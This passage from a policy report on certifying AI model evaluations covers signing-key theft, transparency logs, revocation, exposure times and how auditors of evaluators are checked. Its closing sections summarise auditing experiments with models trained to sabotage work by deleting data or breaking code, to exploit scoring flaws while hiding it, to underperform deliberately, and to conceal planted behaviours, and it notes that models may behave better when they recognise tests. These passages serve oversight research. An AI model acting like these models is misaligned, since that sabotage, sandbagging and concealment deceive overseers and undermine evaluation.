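These figures assume that the thefts are independent. At DigiNotar, one set of administrator rights covered all the signing servers, so three keys on three of those servers would have been little safer than one. A 2-of-3 rule stops a thief who robs one person or breaks into one office, but not one who controls a system that all the holders share or who tricks two of them into approving a false certificate. Evaluators would do better to give the keys to people in different places who use different equipment, and to have each person check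 the test file before signing.

### Histories that show every key change

KERI also gives each identifier a log of its key changes. *The did:webvh DID Method*, by Curran, Jordan and colleagues, describes such a log for decentralized identifiers hosted on ordinary websites. Each entry contains a hash that depends on the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the later ones. Outside "witnesses" can approve new entries, and "watchers" can keep copies.

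A history of this kind exposes a thief who quietly replaces the issuer's key. It also protects against someone who steals a retired key and uses it to write a false version of the history, if the relying party can consult at least one copy of the original. If the thief controls every source the relying party can reach, the false version will look genuine.

A thief who signs certificates with the current key leaves no trace in the key history, because the key has not changed. DigiNotar's intruder, for example, would have left the key history looking normal. Detecting this kind of theft requires a record of the certificates themselves.

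### Transparency logs

Certificate Transparency provides such a record for web certificates. Google engineers developed it in response to DigiNotar and similar failures and published the design in 2013. Chrome has required it for new certificates since 2018. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed, dated promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. Chrome rejects a certificate that arrives without enough of these promises. Anyone can read the logs, so Google can monitor them for certificates issued in its name that it never requested.

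The logs are append-only, so the operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter them without detection. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash covers the whole log. To prove that an entry is included, the operator supplies one hash for each level, which is about log₂ n hashes for n entries, or 30 for a billion web certificates. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries.

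A thief with a working key must therefore log a false web certificate before browsers that enforce the rule will accept it, and the owner of the name can then see it. If this system had existed in 2011, Google could have found the first false web certificate within about a day of 10 July, seven weeks before the warning appeared on the forum.

The log would not have stopped the intruder from issuing that web certificate, or from using it until somebody noticed. It helps only if somebody monitors it. A dishonest operator could also show different people different versions of the log, so monitors have to compare what they see.

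The original paper, *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), compares KERI's key histories with Certificate Transparency, but in KERI each identifier has its own chain of events. An issuer can also add the hash of a document to its chain, so an evaluator could use its key history to record its certificates.

### Why a new key does not settle old signatures

After an issuer discovers a theft and rotates its key, relying parties still hold many documents signed with the old key, most of them genuine. They cannot rely on a document's date to show that it was signed before the theft, because the signer chooses the date. A thief who stole the key yesterday can sign a document dated last year, and the signature will be valid.

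DigiNotar faced this problem on a large scale. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder might have been able to produce web certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. The company's logs could not be relied on to check this, because the intruder controlled the servers that held them. So even certificates that appeared to predate the attack were no longer trustworthy, and industry standards required DigiNotar to revoke them. The servers' databases held about 124,000 certificates, including expired ones, compared with 531 known to be false.

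Credential Engine, a US nonprofit that runs a registry of credential issuers, has a rule for already-signed credentials only in the easier case, a planned key rotation. Those credentials remain valid as long as the old verification key is available. After a compromise, the registry suspends the issuer's identifier until it has verified a replacement key, but its policy has no rule for credentials the issuer has already signed.

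Key histories do not solve the problem by themselves either. In did:webvh, the identifier's owner chooses the date of each entry. The date only has to be later than the previous entry's and no later than the time someone retrieves the entry.

Evidence of a certificate's date has to come from someone other than the issuer, such as a timestamp authority. The issuer sends the authority a hash of the signed certificate, and the authority adds the current time and signs the result. The hash has to cover the issuer's signature as well as the text, or the timestamp would show only that the text existed. An entry in a transparency log also provides evidence of the date and, unlike a private timestamp, makes the certificate visible to everyone.

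Either record proves that the signature existed by a certain time. If that time is before the earliest point at which a thief could have used the key, the issuer made the signature. If it is later, the issuer or the thief could have made it. Without an outside record, the date on the certificate doesn't show when it was signed, because a thief could have backdated it.

The difficulty is then finding c. At DigiNotar, the intruder entered the network on 17 June and was active on a signing server on 1 July, but the first known false web certificate dates from 10 July. Since the intruder had tampered with the logs, the cautious choice would be 17 June. Timestamps also depend on the security of the authority that issues them, because a thief who stole that authority's key as well could backdate again.

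### Seventeen certificates and one stolen key

Suppose a thief copies the signing key of Alder Testing, the invented evaluator, on day 0, and Alder discovers the theft on day 40. Alder's accreditor requires evaluators to log every certificate. Seventeen certificates carry valid signatures from the stolen key. Twelve of them were logged before day 0, and three more on days 5, 18 and 31. The other two are dated well before day 0 but are not in the log.

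| Certificates | What the evidence shows | What happens on day 40 | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 logged before day 0 | Alder signed them, since the thief did not yet have the key | Remain valid | Remain valid until they expire |
| 3 logged after day 0 | Either Alder or the thief could have signed them | Relying parties stop accepting them | Alder signs the genuine ones again and revokes the rest |
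| 2 dated early but never logged | Nothing outside the certificates supports their dates | Relying parties reject them, as they should have done from the start | Stay rejected, unless Alder can show that it forgot to log one |

Suppose Alder's files contain test results for the certificates from days 18 and 31, but not for the one from day 5. Alder signs the two supported certificates again with its new key and declares the day 5 certificate a forgery. For this check, it should use files that the thief could not have altered, such as copies held by its clients or the accreditor. The new certificates should also state the test dates. Otherwise, an insurer that accepts only recent results might mistake a new signature for a new test.

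Alder does not need to sign the 12 older certificates again as long as it publishes the date of the theft and keeps the old verification key available. If investigators later found that the thief might have had the key from day −30, any of the 12 that entered the log during that month would also become doubtful.

The log could also have helped Alder detect the theft sooner. If Alder had compared the log with its own list of certificates every day, it would have found the forgery by day 6 rather than day 40.

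An issuer might benefit from giving a false date for the theft of its key. If Alder had signed an embarrassing certificate on day −10, it could disown the certificate by claiming that the theft happened on day −15. The accreditor should therefore ask for evidence of the theft and, where it can, have someone other than the issuer establish the date.

### Forged certificates for frontier models

A forged certificate for a frontier model would be easier to notice than a forged web certificate, mainly because there would be few genuine ones. If six very large developers came under the FRONTIER Act, their IVOs would have to produce at least 12 reports a year in total. One person could read the whole log. A regulator that received an unexpected certificate could also telephone the evaluator. The evaluator would then learn who was checking, but privacy matters less for a company's model than it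 does for Pat.

However, AI developers would have less reason to watch the log than Google did. Google was a victim of the false web certificates in its name and wanted to find them. A developer would want to find a forged certificate listing its model as dangerous, but it might benefit from one listing the model as safe, and might even have paid for it. The evaluator and the accreditor would therefore have to watch the log themselves.

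Issuing few certificates also gives no protection if the forger shows a forged one privately to a single customer. For example, someone might sell a modified copy of an open-weight model with a forged certificate containing the modified file's hash. The customer would be safe only if it refused any certificate missing from the log.

Even a short delay in revoking a forged certificate could do serious harm. If the certificate persuaded a regulator to let a developer publish a model's weights, revoking it the next day would not undo the release.

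### Authorship and judgement

The defences in this section are practical for an evaluator that issues few certificates, and together they would make the correction premise fairly plausible for stolen keys. The evaluator could keep its key in hardware that is switched off between uses, require two people to sign, commit to its next key in advance and log everything. Most thefts would then fail or be discovered quickly, and the evaluator could show which certificates were its own.

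All of these measures protect a certificate's authorship, but they don't check whether its claims are true. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly argue in *AI Identity* that a credential can verify what an AI agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do. If Alder tests Model M carelessly for one afternoon and then certifies that it gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, two honest employees can approve the certificate, the hardware will sign it and the log will accept it. The log would at least make it hard for Alder to deny later that it signed the certificate, or to change the date.

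## Withdrawing a single certificate

An evaluator may have to withdraw a certificate even if it has kept its key safe and tested the model carefully, for example because the developer has since given the model new tools. The correction premise also covers this case.

### Revocation, suspension, expiry and replacement

Revocation withdraws a certificate permanently before its end date, and suspension withdraws it temporarily. Expiry takes effect automatically on the end date that the issuer wrote into the certificate. In a replacement, the issuer signs a newer certificate, which need not make the old one false. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), the W3C standard for publishing such changes, makes revocation irreversible and suspension reversible. It has a separate signal for replacement, "refresh", which leaves the old certificate valid.

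A revoked certificate may still contain a true claim. Longley and colleagues give the example of a university that revokes a digital credential because someone has compromised its signature mechanism, while the degree itself remains valid. Alder Testing might revoke a certificate that misspells the developer's name. A relying party that sees only "revoked" cannot distinguish a clerical error from a dangerous model, so an accreditor should require evaluators to give a reason for each revocation.

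Industry rules quoted by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, forbid suspending web certificates. AI evaluators would need suspension more than web certificate issuers do, because retesting a model can take weeks and the evaluator may not know whether to revoke the certificate until the retest is finished.

### One bit for each certificate

W3C's method uses a list of bits, one for each certificate. Every bit is initially 0. Suppose Alder assigns number 7 to its certificate for version 3 of Model M. The certificate contains this number and the web address of Alder's revocation list. Bits are numbered from the left, starting at 0, so bit 7 is the eighth. When Alder revokes the certificate, the first eight bits change from 00000000 to 00000001, and Alder signs and publishes the new list. An insurer's software downloads the list, checks the signature, confirms that the list is for revocations and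 reads bit 7. Alder would use a second list for suspensions.

The standard list has 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes, and compresses to a few hundred bytes when few of the bits are 1. Its length protects privacy. If the employer in the earlier example asked the university about Pat's degree alone, the university would learn that Pat was applying for a job. If the employer downloads the whole list, the university learns only that someone is checking one of its many graduates. Longley and colleagues recommend assigning numbers at random, so that nobody can tell from a number how recent a credential is. Alder might have only 17 certificates on its list, so downloading it would hide very little, but relying parties need less privacy when they check a company's model.

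Relying parties keep a copy of the list so that they don't have to download it for every check. The issuer can state how long they should wait before fetching a new one, but this setting is optional and has no default. If Alder sets it to 24 hours and an insurer downloads the list one hour before Alder revokes certificate 7, the insurer may go on accepting the certificate for another 23 hours.

The list and the certificate can have different issuers. This matters for AI because an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may be reluctant to revoke that developer's certificate. The certificate could refer to two lists, one kept by Alder and one by its accreditor, and relying parties could reject it if the bit were set in either list. The accreditor could then revoke the certificate when Alder would not, but it could also harm a developer by revoking a certificate by mistake.

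### Other ways to publish a certificate's status

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a similar list for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. In November 2026 the draft was with the editors who prepare IETF documents for publication. An entry can be "valid", "invalid" or "suspended", so an issuer does not need a separate list for suspensions.

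The IETF list numbers the bits in each byte from the right, while W3C's numbers them from the left. Software that read Alder's 00000001 in the IETF order would find 0 at position 7 and treat the revoked certificate as valid. An accreditor should therefore choose one format and publish test cases.

An older method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, lets a browser ask a certificate authority whether a single web certificate has been revoked. The authority can give an up-to-date answer, but it also learns which website the visitor is about to visit. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit certificate authority, switched off its service on 6 August 2025, mainly for this reason. At its peak, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Let's Encrypt now reports revocations only by publishing lists of revoked certificates.

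An issuer can also avoid status checks by signing certificates that last only a few days. If something goes wrong, it doesn't renew them. Looker and colleagues note that this puts a greater burden on the issuer, which has to keep signing new ones.

| Method | What the relying party does | What the issuer can learn | If no answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C list | Downloads the list and reads one bit | Someone is checking one of the certificates on the list | The software reports an error, and the relying party decides |
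| IETF list | Downloads the list and reads one value | The same | The relying party should reject the certificate |
| Online query | Asks about one certificate | Which certificate someone is checking | Most browsers accept the certificate |
| Short-lived certificate | Reads the expiry date | Nothing | No answer is needed |

### Why revocation often failed on the web

The worst weakness of online queries was that browsers accepted the certificate when no answer arrived, a policy called soft-fail. Rejecting it is called hard-fail. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, explains why browsers chose soft-fail. Status servers were sometimes unreachable, and hotel networks often blocked them until a guest had logged in. Under hard-fail, an attacker could also have made many websites unreachable by overloading one status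 server.

According to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), most browsers that query a server for a web certificate's revocation status still accept the certificate when the server does not answer. ImperialViolet (2012) compared these soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker who wants to use a revoked certificate must usually intercept the victim's traffic, and can then block the status query as well.

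Attackers could also reuse old status responses. A website can attach a recent signed status response to its web certificate, which saves the browser a query. These responses are usually valid for several days, so an attacker can save one issued before the revocation and keep attaching it until it expires.

Revoking many certificates at once was expensive too. In April 2014, the internet company Cloudflare replaced and revoked all the web certificates it managed for its customers after the discovery of Heartbleed, a software flaw that could expose websites' keys. Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that the revocation list of its main certificate authority grew from about 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Cloudflare estimated that the extra downloads would have cost about $400,000 a month.

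Disruption to customers can be a greater obstacle to revocation than bandwidth. In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had left an underscore out of one of its checks that customers controlled their domains. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke 83,267 web certificates, but it took five days. Rowley (2024) reports in *DigiCert*, the company's incident report, that many customers missed the notices and some thought the email was phishing. One customer obtained a court order forbidding revocation before the 24 hours were up. DigiCert tried to work out which customers had exceptional reasons for delay, but the requests overwhelmed its staff and it gave almost everyone the full five days.

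*Revocation Timelines* (Wilson, 2024) describes "numerous incidents" of a similar kind, in which certificate authorities missed a five-day deadline that applies to other faults. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) found that 8 in 9 web certificates that outlive the registration of their domain names are never revoked and end only by expiring.

Technology has since solved part of the problem. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how desktop Firefox now downloads a compressed record of all revoked certificates in the public transparency logs. Firefox updates the record every 12 hours, downloading an average of 300 kilobytes a day, and checks each website against it without contacting anyone. Chrome's equivalent list contained only about 35,000 of four million revocations. But neither browser can reject a certificate that its issuer should have revoked but did not.

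An insurer can check AI certificates more easily than a browser can check website certificates. The full list of revocations would be tiny, and an insurer that cannot reach the server can refuse the certificate for now (hard-fail) and try again the next day. The developer usually cannot block the insurer's connection. Similarly, ImperialViolet notes that someone who emails a harmful signed program often cannot intercept the recipient's status check. A developer could still give the insurer an old copy of the status list, since W3C's format allows the holder to supply it, so the insurer should fetch the list itself.

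The DigiCert case is harder to prevent by technical means. A developer with billions in revenue has more reason and more money to go to court than a customer with a few web certificates. An evaluator's contract should therefore state in advance when it may suspend or revoke, and require the developer to tell customers. Such a clause might not prevent a lawsuit, but it would help the evaluator answer one quickly.

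### The move to shorter lifetimes

Web certificate authorities and browser makers have responded to these failures partly by making certificates expire sooner. Their joint standards body, the CA/Browser Forum, voted for this in April 2025 in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), with 25 certificate authorities in favour, none against and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. The ballot argues that a certificate describes the facts at the time of issue and becomes less reliable as they change. It also argues that relying on revocation alone is untenable because revocation requires several parties to act, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

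The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* limit new web certificates to a lifetime of 200 days, down from 398 days before 15 March 2026. The limit falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. Let's Encrypt is shortening lifetimes faster. Its certificates last 90 days by default, and subscribers can choose six-day ones, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* announces a default of 64 days from February 2027 and 45 days from February 2028.

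Frequent renewal works on the web because software can confirm control of a domain in seconds, but an AI evaluation takes people weeks. The least demanding audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs $300,000 to $600,000, so repeating it every 47 days would cost about $2.4 million to $4.8 million a year for one model. A developer might respond by asking for shallower audits, which would make each certificate less reliable.

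A cheaper option is to confirm regularly that an evaluation still applies, without repeating it. ImperialViolet suggested a version of this for the web, in which a long-lived certificate counts only if it comes with a recent status response. Alder could evaluate Model M twice a year and sign a short statement each week that it knows of no reason to withdraw the certificate. If Alder stopped signing, the certificate would lapse within a week. This might also help if a developer went to court to keep its certificate, since a judge would probably be more willing to forbid a revocation for a few days than to order Alder to sign a statement it no longer believes.

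The weekly statement could become a formality. Before signing, Alder would have to check incident reports, the developer's list of changes and new research on the model. Otherwise, the statement would show only that Alder's computer was still running.

### How long relying parties remain exposed

The exposure from a faulty certificate is the time between the appearance of the fault and the moment when a relying party stops depending on the certificate. It has four parts:

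exposure = time to discover the fault + time to decide + time until the cached status expires + time until the relying party acts

Suppose that on day 0 a new tool makes Model M much better at hacking. Nobody notices for 30 days, and Alder takes another 7 days to decide to revoke the certificate. The insurer's copy of the status list is out of date for one more day, and the insurer then needs 14 days to change its policy. The exposure lasts 30 + 7 + 1 + 14 = 52 days.

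Without revocation, a certificate might last 180 days, about the longest interval the FRONTIER Act allows between an IVO's reports. If faults are equally likely to appear on any day, such a certificate has on average 90 days left when a fault appears. Revocation typically cuts this exposure to 52 days, a saving of 38 days. The average saving is slightly larger because some faults appear less than 52 days before the certificate expires. If relying parties stop using the certificate on its expiry date, which they know in advance, the average exposure with revocation is 52 − 52²/(2 × 180), or about 44 days.

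A certificate that lasted 89 days and was never revoked would have the same average, which supports the argument for shorter lifetimes. But this holds only if the evaluator finds the fault before signing the next certificate. If Alder repeated the old tests without the new tool, it would renew the faulty certificate and the exposure would continue.

The four parts also differ in how much they can be shortened. Updating the status list every hour instead of every day would save less than a day out of 52. Web engineers have worked hard on this part because a stolen web certificate can do harm within minutes. Halving the time to discover the fault would save 15 days. The insurer could shorten its own 14 days by stating in the policy what happens when a certificate ends. A hospital that had built its records system around Model M might need much longer than 14 days to replace the model.

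### Events that should end or suspend an AI certificate

No technical standard settles which events should count, who may act on them or when the developer should be heard. One reasonable arrangement would be:

| Event | What happens to the certificate | Who can trigger it | The developer's hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | It does not cover the new version; the evaluator issues a replacement after testing | The developer, which must report the change; anyone who can compare the hashes | Afterwards, if the developer thinks the change is trivial |
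| New tools | The evaluator suspends any safety verdict that assumed the old tools | The developer, by giving notice; the evaluator, if it finds out first | Before launch, when the developer can ask for a test of the new tools |
| A better way of drawing out hidden abilities | The evaluator suspends the verdict, retests and then restores or revokes it | Anyone may submit evidence; the evaluator or accreditor decides | Seven days to reply before suspension, unless the danger is urgent |
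| A serious incident | Immediate suspension | The evaluator, accreditor or regulator | Within days after suspension |

An issuer seldom needs to revoke a certificate because a model's weights have changed. If some customers still use version 3 after the developer releases version 4, the version 3 certificate may be as good as before, and revoking it would mislead them. Alder should state that the certificate does not cover version 4 and, once it has tested that version, use the "refresh" signal to point to the new certificate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial" modification of a model, according to the Act's official *Section-by-Section Summary*. Evaluators could use the same criteria to decide which changes need a new test.

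A better way of drawing out a model's abilities can undermine its certificate even if the model has not changed. If a researcher finds instructions that greatly raise Model M's score on hacking tasks, the same instructions might work on every model that Alder tested with its old method. One flaw in the procedure could call many certificates into question on the same day, as DigiCert's missing underscore did. Alder might have enough staff to retest two models that month but not ten, so it would need a plan for deciding which to retest first. Since December 2025, certificate authorities have had to state in their published policies that they maintain and test plans for mass revocation, and an AI accreditor could require the same.

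Almost anyone might discover such a weakness, including the developer's competitors, so anyone should be able to submit evidence. But submitters should not be able to set the status bit, because a rival could then suspend a competitor's certificate on the day of a major sale. Evaluators should also be careful about what they publish. Looker and colleagues warn that a "suspended" status can reveal private information about a holder. If an AI model's suspension is public, attackers could infer that it has an unrepaired weakness and look for it. Alder could at first publish a general reason and send the details only to the developer and the regulator.

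The FRONTIER Act usefully defines a serious incident, which it calls a "critical safety incident", to include unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed for that purpose, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report these incidents to the Under Secretary, but the summary includes no requirement to tell customers or insurers. A certificate's terms could fill this gap by requiring the developer to notify the evaluator at the same time.

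A fair hearing could also follow the Act's rules for emergency orders. Before the Secretary of Commerce restricts a model, the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

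An evaluator suspending a certificate should not always have to meet the same burden of proof as a regulator issuing an emergency order, because an order forbids the developer to do something, while a suspension withdraws only the evaluator's own endorsement. Alder should be able to suspend a certificate once its evidence no longer supports the claim, even if it cannot prove that the model is dangerous. The developer's best objection is that suspension works like a ban, since customers may be unable to buy an uncertified model. This objection is strong if a law or most contracts require a certificate. In that case, the accreditor should provide a fast appeal to people who did not make the original decision, and the suspension should stay in force during the appeal.

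### Hosted models, published weights and internal use

Revocation works best for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and reaches customers over the internet. The developer can switch it off, remove the new tool or return to a certified version, and the change reaches every customer at once. If the developer's service checked the status list automatically, the last part of the exposure could fall from 14 days to minutes. But revocation does not itself switch anything off, and the developer may prefer to keep selling, so a contract or a regulator would have to require it to act. Automatic shutdown is also risky, since a mistaken revocation could interrupt a hospital's service. Returning to an earlier certified version, if one is available, would usually be safer.

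Published weights are much harder to deal with. Anyone who has downloaded the files can keep running them after Alder revokes the certificate, and can copy them for others. Revocation still has some effect, because insurers can refuse cover and cloud companies can decline to host files with the listed hash. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, and a criminal running the model at home has no reason to check Alder's list. The exposure might still be 52 days for careful users, but it continues indefinitely for the people a biosecurity certificate is supposed to guard against.

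A certificate used to justify publishing weights therefore has to be reliable before publication. The evaluator should test the model without its safety filters, with further training and with tools that a determined attacker could add, because it cannot count on correcting the verdict later. Publication lets more researchers examine the model, so they may find its weaknesses sooner. This helps the developer improve its next model, but it does not retrieve the copies already published. If the evaluator cannot confidently rule out a severe danger, a regulator should not treat the option of revoking the certificate as a safeguard.

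A developer may also use a powerful model only inside its own company, perhaps to write software or do research. Then there may be no customer or insurer to check the certificate, and the company could ignore a revocation without anyone outside noticing. An internal model can still escape control or help an employee cause harm. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and would allow the Secretary to restrict that use through emergency orders. For a certificate to matter here, someone with power over the company must rely on it. That could be a regulator that receives every change of status directly, or a board whose rules require staff to stop using the model when its certificate is suspended.

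## Finding out that an evaluator is unreliable

An evaluator can withdraw a faulty certificate only after someone has noticed the fault. If the fault lies in the evaluator's own judgement, the evaluator is badly placed to notice it and may prefer not to look. Finding the fault therefore depends on outsiders, who have little evidence. The certificate's signature is valid, so it passes every automatic check. Most of the evidence is confidential, so an insurer sees a conclusion and perhaps a redacted report, but not the test results behind them. Waiting for harm doesn't help much either, because an evaluator that overlooks a rare danger may have the same clean record as a careful one for years.

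### Four causes of unreliable judgement

An honest but incompetent evaluator tends to err in both directions, missing real dangers and raising alarms about harmless behaviour. An evaluator that depends on its client errs mostly in the client's favour, and the same staff might be stricter with a model from a developer that isn't a client.

An evaluator that tests too narrowly can mislead people even if everything it reports is accurate. Suppose Alder Testing asks Model M for help with cyberattacks only in English and certifies that the model gives none. The certificate will mislead anyone who assumes that Alder tried other languages. An evaluator commits fraud when it knows its statement is false, for example because it never ran the tests.

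| Cause | Typical sign | Best chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Errors in both directions; misses faults that others find | Tests with planted faults |
| Dependence on the client | Errors nearly all in the client's favour; findings that soften between draft and final report | Repeat measurements by someone the client did not choose |
| Too narrow a scope | Accurate results, but harm from something the evaluator never tested | A second evaluation with different methods; incident reports |
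| Fraud | Missing raw data; a fee or timetable too small for the work | Inspection of files; whistleblowers |

The same evaluator can show several of these signs. If it cuts its fee to keep a client, it may first skip tests and later invent results.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on dependence comes from factory audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the air and wastewater. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a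 row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues left 240 of them under the usual system and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the usual system reported paying about 24,000.
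3. Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that figure by about 80%, to between 5% and 6%. Average pollution also fell, mainly because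 the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were stricter under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution when they had reason to, so incompetence cannot explain the difference. Under the usual system, the typical fee was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors had probably not taken them all.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed because they were introduced as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers did not introduce it at random. Duflo and colleagues think that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and still sell a favourable report if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients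 if auditors weren't assigned at random. The full package did not end false reporting, since 39% of auditors' particle readings under the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

The experiment is good evidence that the power to punish false reports achieves little if nobody checks them. It also strengthens the case for having the accreditor assign and pay evaluators, rather than only banning payment by result.

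Low fees were a warning sign in Gujarat, and an accreditor could easily watch for them too. An evaluator that charged far less than the $300,000 minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate would deserve a visit. Results that cluster just below a limit would be harder to spot. Hundreds of readings made that pattern obvious in Gujarat, but IVOs might produce a dozen reports a year between them.

The larger difference is that smoke is easy to measure again. Two technicians with the same instrument should get similar readings, and everyone agrees on what the readings mean. Repeating an AI evaluation takes weeks, and the result depends on how the evaluator questions the model. Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms able to do much the same work, but an accreditor that assigned AI evaluators at random might send cybersecurity specialists to judge biological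 risks.

Surprise visits would also be less effective for checking AI models. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, which is one reason to make the repeat visits unannounced. An AI model may recognise a test from its content and behave better, even if nobody has warned the developer.

The auditors in Gujarat could have found the truth and often chose not to report it. Better incentives might make an AI evaluator more candid, but they would not give it a method it lacks, such as a way to detect a model that hides its abilities.

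### Inspecting the evaluator's files

An inspector can read an evaluator's working papers and judge whether they support its conclusion. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, do this with auditors and record a serious deficiency when one signed an opinion without enough evidence. The opinion may still be correct, just as METR could agree with Anthropic's risk estimate while finding the case for it inadequate. This approach suits rare harms because the inspector does not have to wait for one to happen.

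Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 29% of the audits they examined in 2020, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025). For the four largest firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), the rate was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that their rate fell to 8% in 2025, while two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

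Inspectors choose which audits of listed companies to review largely by risk, so these rates probably overstate how common deficiencies are. The rates are still high for an old profession with detailed standards. AI evaluation is much younger, so if an accreditor's inspectors find almost nothing wrong, the accreditor should first check whether the inspections are thorough enough.

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's legal office, asks that question about the board itself. By his calculation, a fall from 20% to 8% would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in a single year. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, had replaced all but one of the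 board's members and cut its budget. Audit firms see draft reports and have 30 days to contest the findings, but the law keeps these exchanges secret.

Kramer admits that any explanation is speculative. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from a body that represents audit firms, describes the lower rates as a sign of meaningful progress, but adds that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Outsiders cannot tell whether auditing improved or inspection became laxer, because either would lower the published rate. An accreditor of AI evaluators could make the two easier to tell apart by publishing how many draft findings it dropped after an evaluator objected, and why.

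Inspection would only work if evaluators kept their prompts, settings and raw results. Brundage and colleagues want reports detailed enough for another auditor with the same access to reproduce the key steps. But records don't show tests that nobody thought of, so an evaluator could keep good records and still have too narrow a scope.

### Searching for planted faults

In a proficiency test, an examiner gives the evaluator models with known faults, usually ones the examiner planted. This tests directly whether the evaluator can find faults, while reviewing files gives only indirect evidence of that ability.

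In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams searched a language model for a hidden objective without knowing what it was. The researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in how others scored its answers, and to hide that it did. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. It also cites an exercise in which auditors who could only query models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

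Anthropic has tested its own auditing method in a similar way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which used these conversations to classify all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing, with even odds for each model, would get all five right one time in 32.

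On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it averaged scores and wrote its overall summary. An accreditor should therefore examine how evaluators get from individual results to a verdict, especially if they rely on AI for the summary. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was fairly easy. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and one wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

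Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used only ordinary chat, and in 58% when it also had the best additional tool.

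The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and in 22% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably succeed more often. Even so, an accreditor could make the same evaluator look good or bad by choosing how to plant the faults.

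### False alarms

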